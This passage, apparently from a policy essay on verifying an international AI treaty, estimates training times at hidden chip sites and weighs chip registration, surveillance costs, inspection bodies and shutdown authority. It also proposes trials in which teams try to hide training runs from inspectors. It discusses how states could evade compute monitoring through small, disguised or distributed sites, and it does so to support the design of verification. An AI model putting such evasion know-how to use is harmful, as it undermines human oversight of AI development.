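A state that already has the chips needs only enough time to train the model. The table assumes H100s running at full speed. Real training is often less than half as fast, so it would take longer than the table shows.

| Chips at a hidden site | Can satellites find it? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 | Time for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 4 months | 32 years | 317 years |
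| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless disguised | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and it is hard to disguise | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

Controlling the large sites would be enough at first under MacAskill's threshold of 10^27 FLOP, because any site too small for satellites to find would need more than three years to complete a training run that large. It would not be enough even now under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden chips could reach in under two weeks.

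Better algorithms shorten these times. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, then after four years a site with 10,000 H100s could match today's 10^27 run in two weeks instead of three years. After about one year of progress at that rate, a site just too small for satellites to detect could match the run within a year, and after a little over three years, so could a site with 1,000 chips. If governments want at least a year's warning, monitoring only the large sites would then no longer be enough, even under the higher threshold.

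Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model over ordinary networks, could make that point come sooner. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each might do the work of one with 10,000 without looking unusual from above. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still send text to users, but could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train efficiently with them. The limits would help only with chips that inspectors knew about.

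Hidden chips become a bigger problem as the world's stock grows. If 5% of chips remain untraced, doubling the stock doubles the number that could be hidden. Registering new chips at the factory would prevent this, because a violator could then hide only older ones. Registration would be more useful than searching for secret buildings, and governments could begin it while chip production remains concentrated.

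By the time secure meters are widespread, a training run equivalent to one that takes 10^27 operations today might be small enough to escape monitoring. Ansari's estimates imply that the meters would be widespread in five and a half to eight years. If progress continues at the same rate, the equivalent run would then need between about 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^23 operations. At the lower figure, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep without monitoring could finish it in about four months. However, the rate of progress is unlikely to stay the same for eight years.

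### Whether monitoring chips requires wide surveillance

Thedavidsj's claim that inspectors must learn what users are doing is too strong for a treaty with a high threshold. Satellites and chip registers reveal nothing about individual users, and a power probe shows only what kind of work a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues would check only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years.

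A lower threshold would require governments to track every specialised AI chip, including those in universities and small companies. That is intrusive, but more like registering aircraft than reading people's messages. Thedavidsj's claim becomes much stronger once ordinary computers can do dangerous training.

The research ban in MIRI's draft would delay that point but intrude on people sooner. An idea for a better algorithm can fit in a notebook, so inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, some aimed at organisations doing high-risk research and others at secret projects, and includes loss of privacy among their drawbacks.

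### Who would hold the data and the off switch

In most arms agreements between two countries, the countries inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 agreements. Of the 61 used in two-party agreements, 58 relied on the parties' own inspectors, compared with 53% of those used in agreements among several parties. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at a missile plant in Utah, while the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its own staff for about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 sites (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). The Centre expects AI agreements to need a mixture of these models.

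A single agency could treat all members alike and share its findings with countries that have no spies or satellites. But it would hold a map of the world's computing power and perhaps samples of the most valuable models, so foreign spies would want to infiltrate it and powerful members would want to control it. If the agency could also shut down data centres, whoever captured it would gain that power as well as the information.

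Joint inspection by the United States and China would be easier to start, because each would trust its own inspectors, but other countries would have to trust what the two reported. If shutting down an AI system required both to agree, the violator could refuse, and if either could act alone, it could disable its rival's AI on a false accusation.

Dividing the powers among several parties avoids some of this. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the monitoring system. If any three of five countries could order a shutdown, the accused country could not block it and no country could order it alone, though three allies still could. The inspected state could keep its own records, as in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, and hand over only the samples that inspectors chose. An agency might then judge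 the evidence without storing everyone's secrets or having any power over enforcement.

As with MacAskill's kill switches, waiting for several approvals could take too long. The agreement could let any key-holder order a brief pause of a disputed run, but require three to extend it. Each country could have only a few such orders a year, so that it could not keep a rival's data centres idle with repeated accusations.

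### Trials that governments could run now

The dispute is partly an engineering question, and a realistic trial could answer much of it. One team would run a data centre with thousands of chips and try to hide a training run in it. A second team would look for the run using only power probes, network taps and samples of records. A third team would receive everything the second had seen and try to reconstruct the operator's models, code or customers' data. The trial would measure both quantities in Coe and Vaynman's condition, the chance of detection and the amount of information that inspection reveals.

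Supporters of verification would expect inspectors to catch nearly every large run and the third team to learn little, while critics would expect inspectors to succeed only after seeing the code and data. To test the weakest check directly, governments could also set up disguised sites with 1,000 and 10,000 chips on their own territory and ask an ally's intelligence agency to find them.

Each side would have to trust the results, so American and Chinese engineers would ideally run the trials together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, already explores how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. The engineers could begin with an old data centre and a model that is no longer secret, so that a failed test would do little harm to either side.
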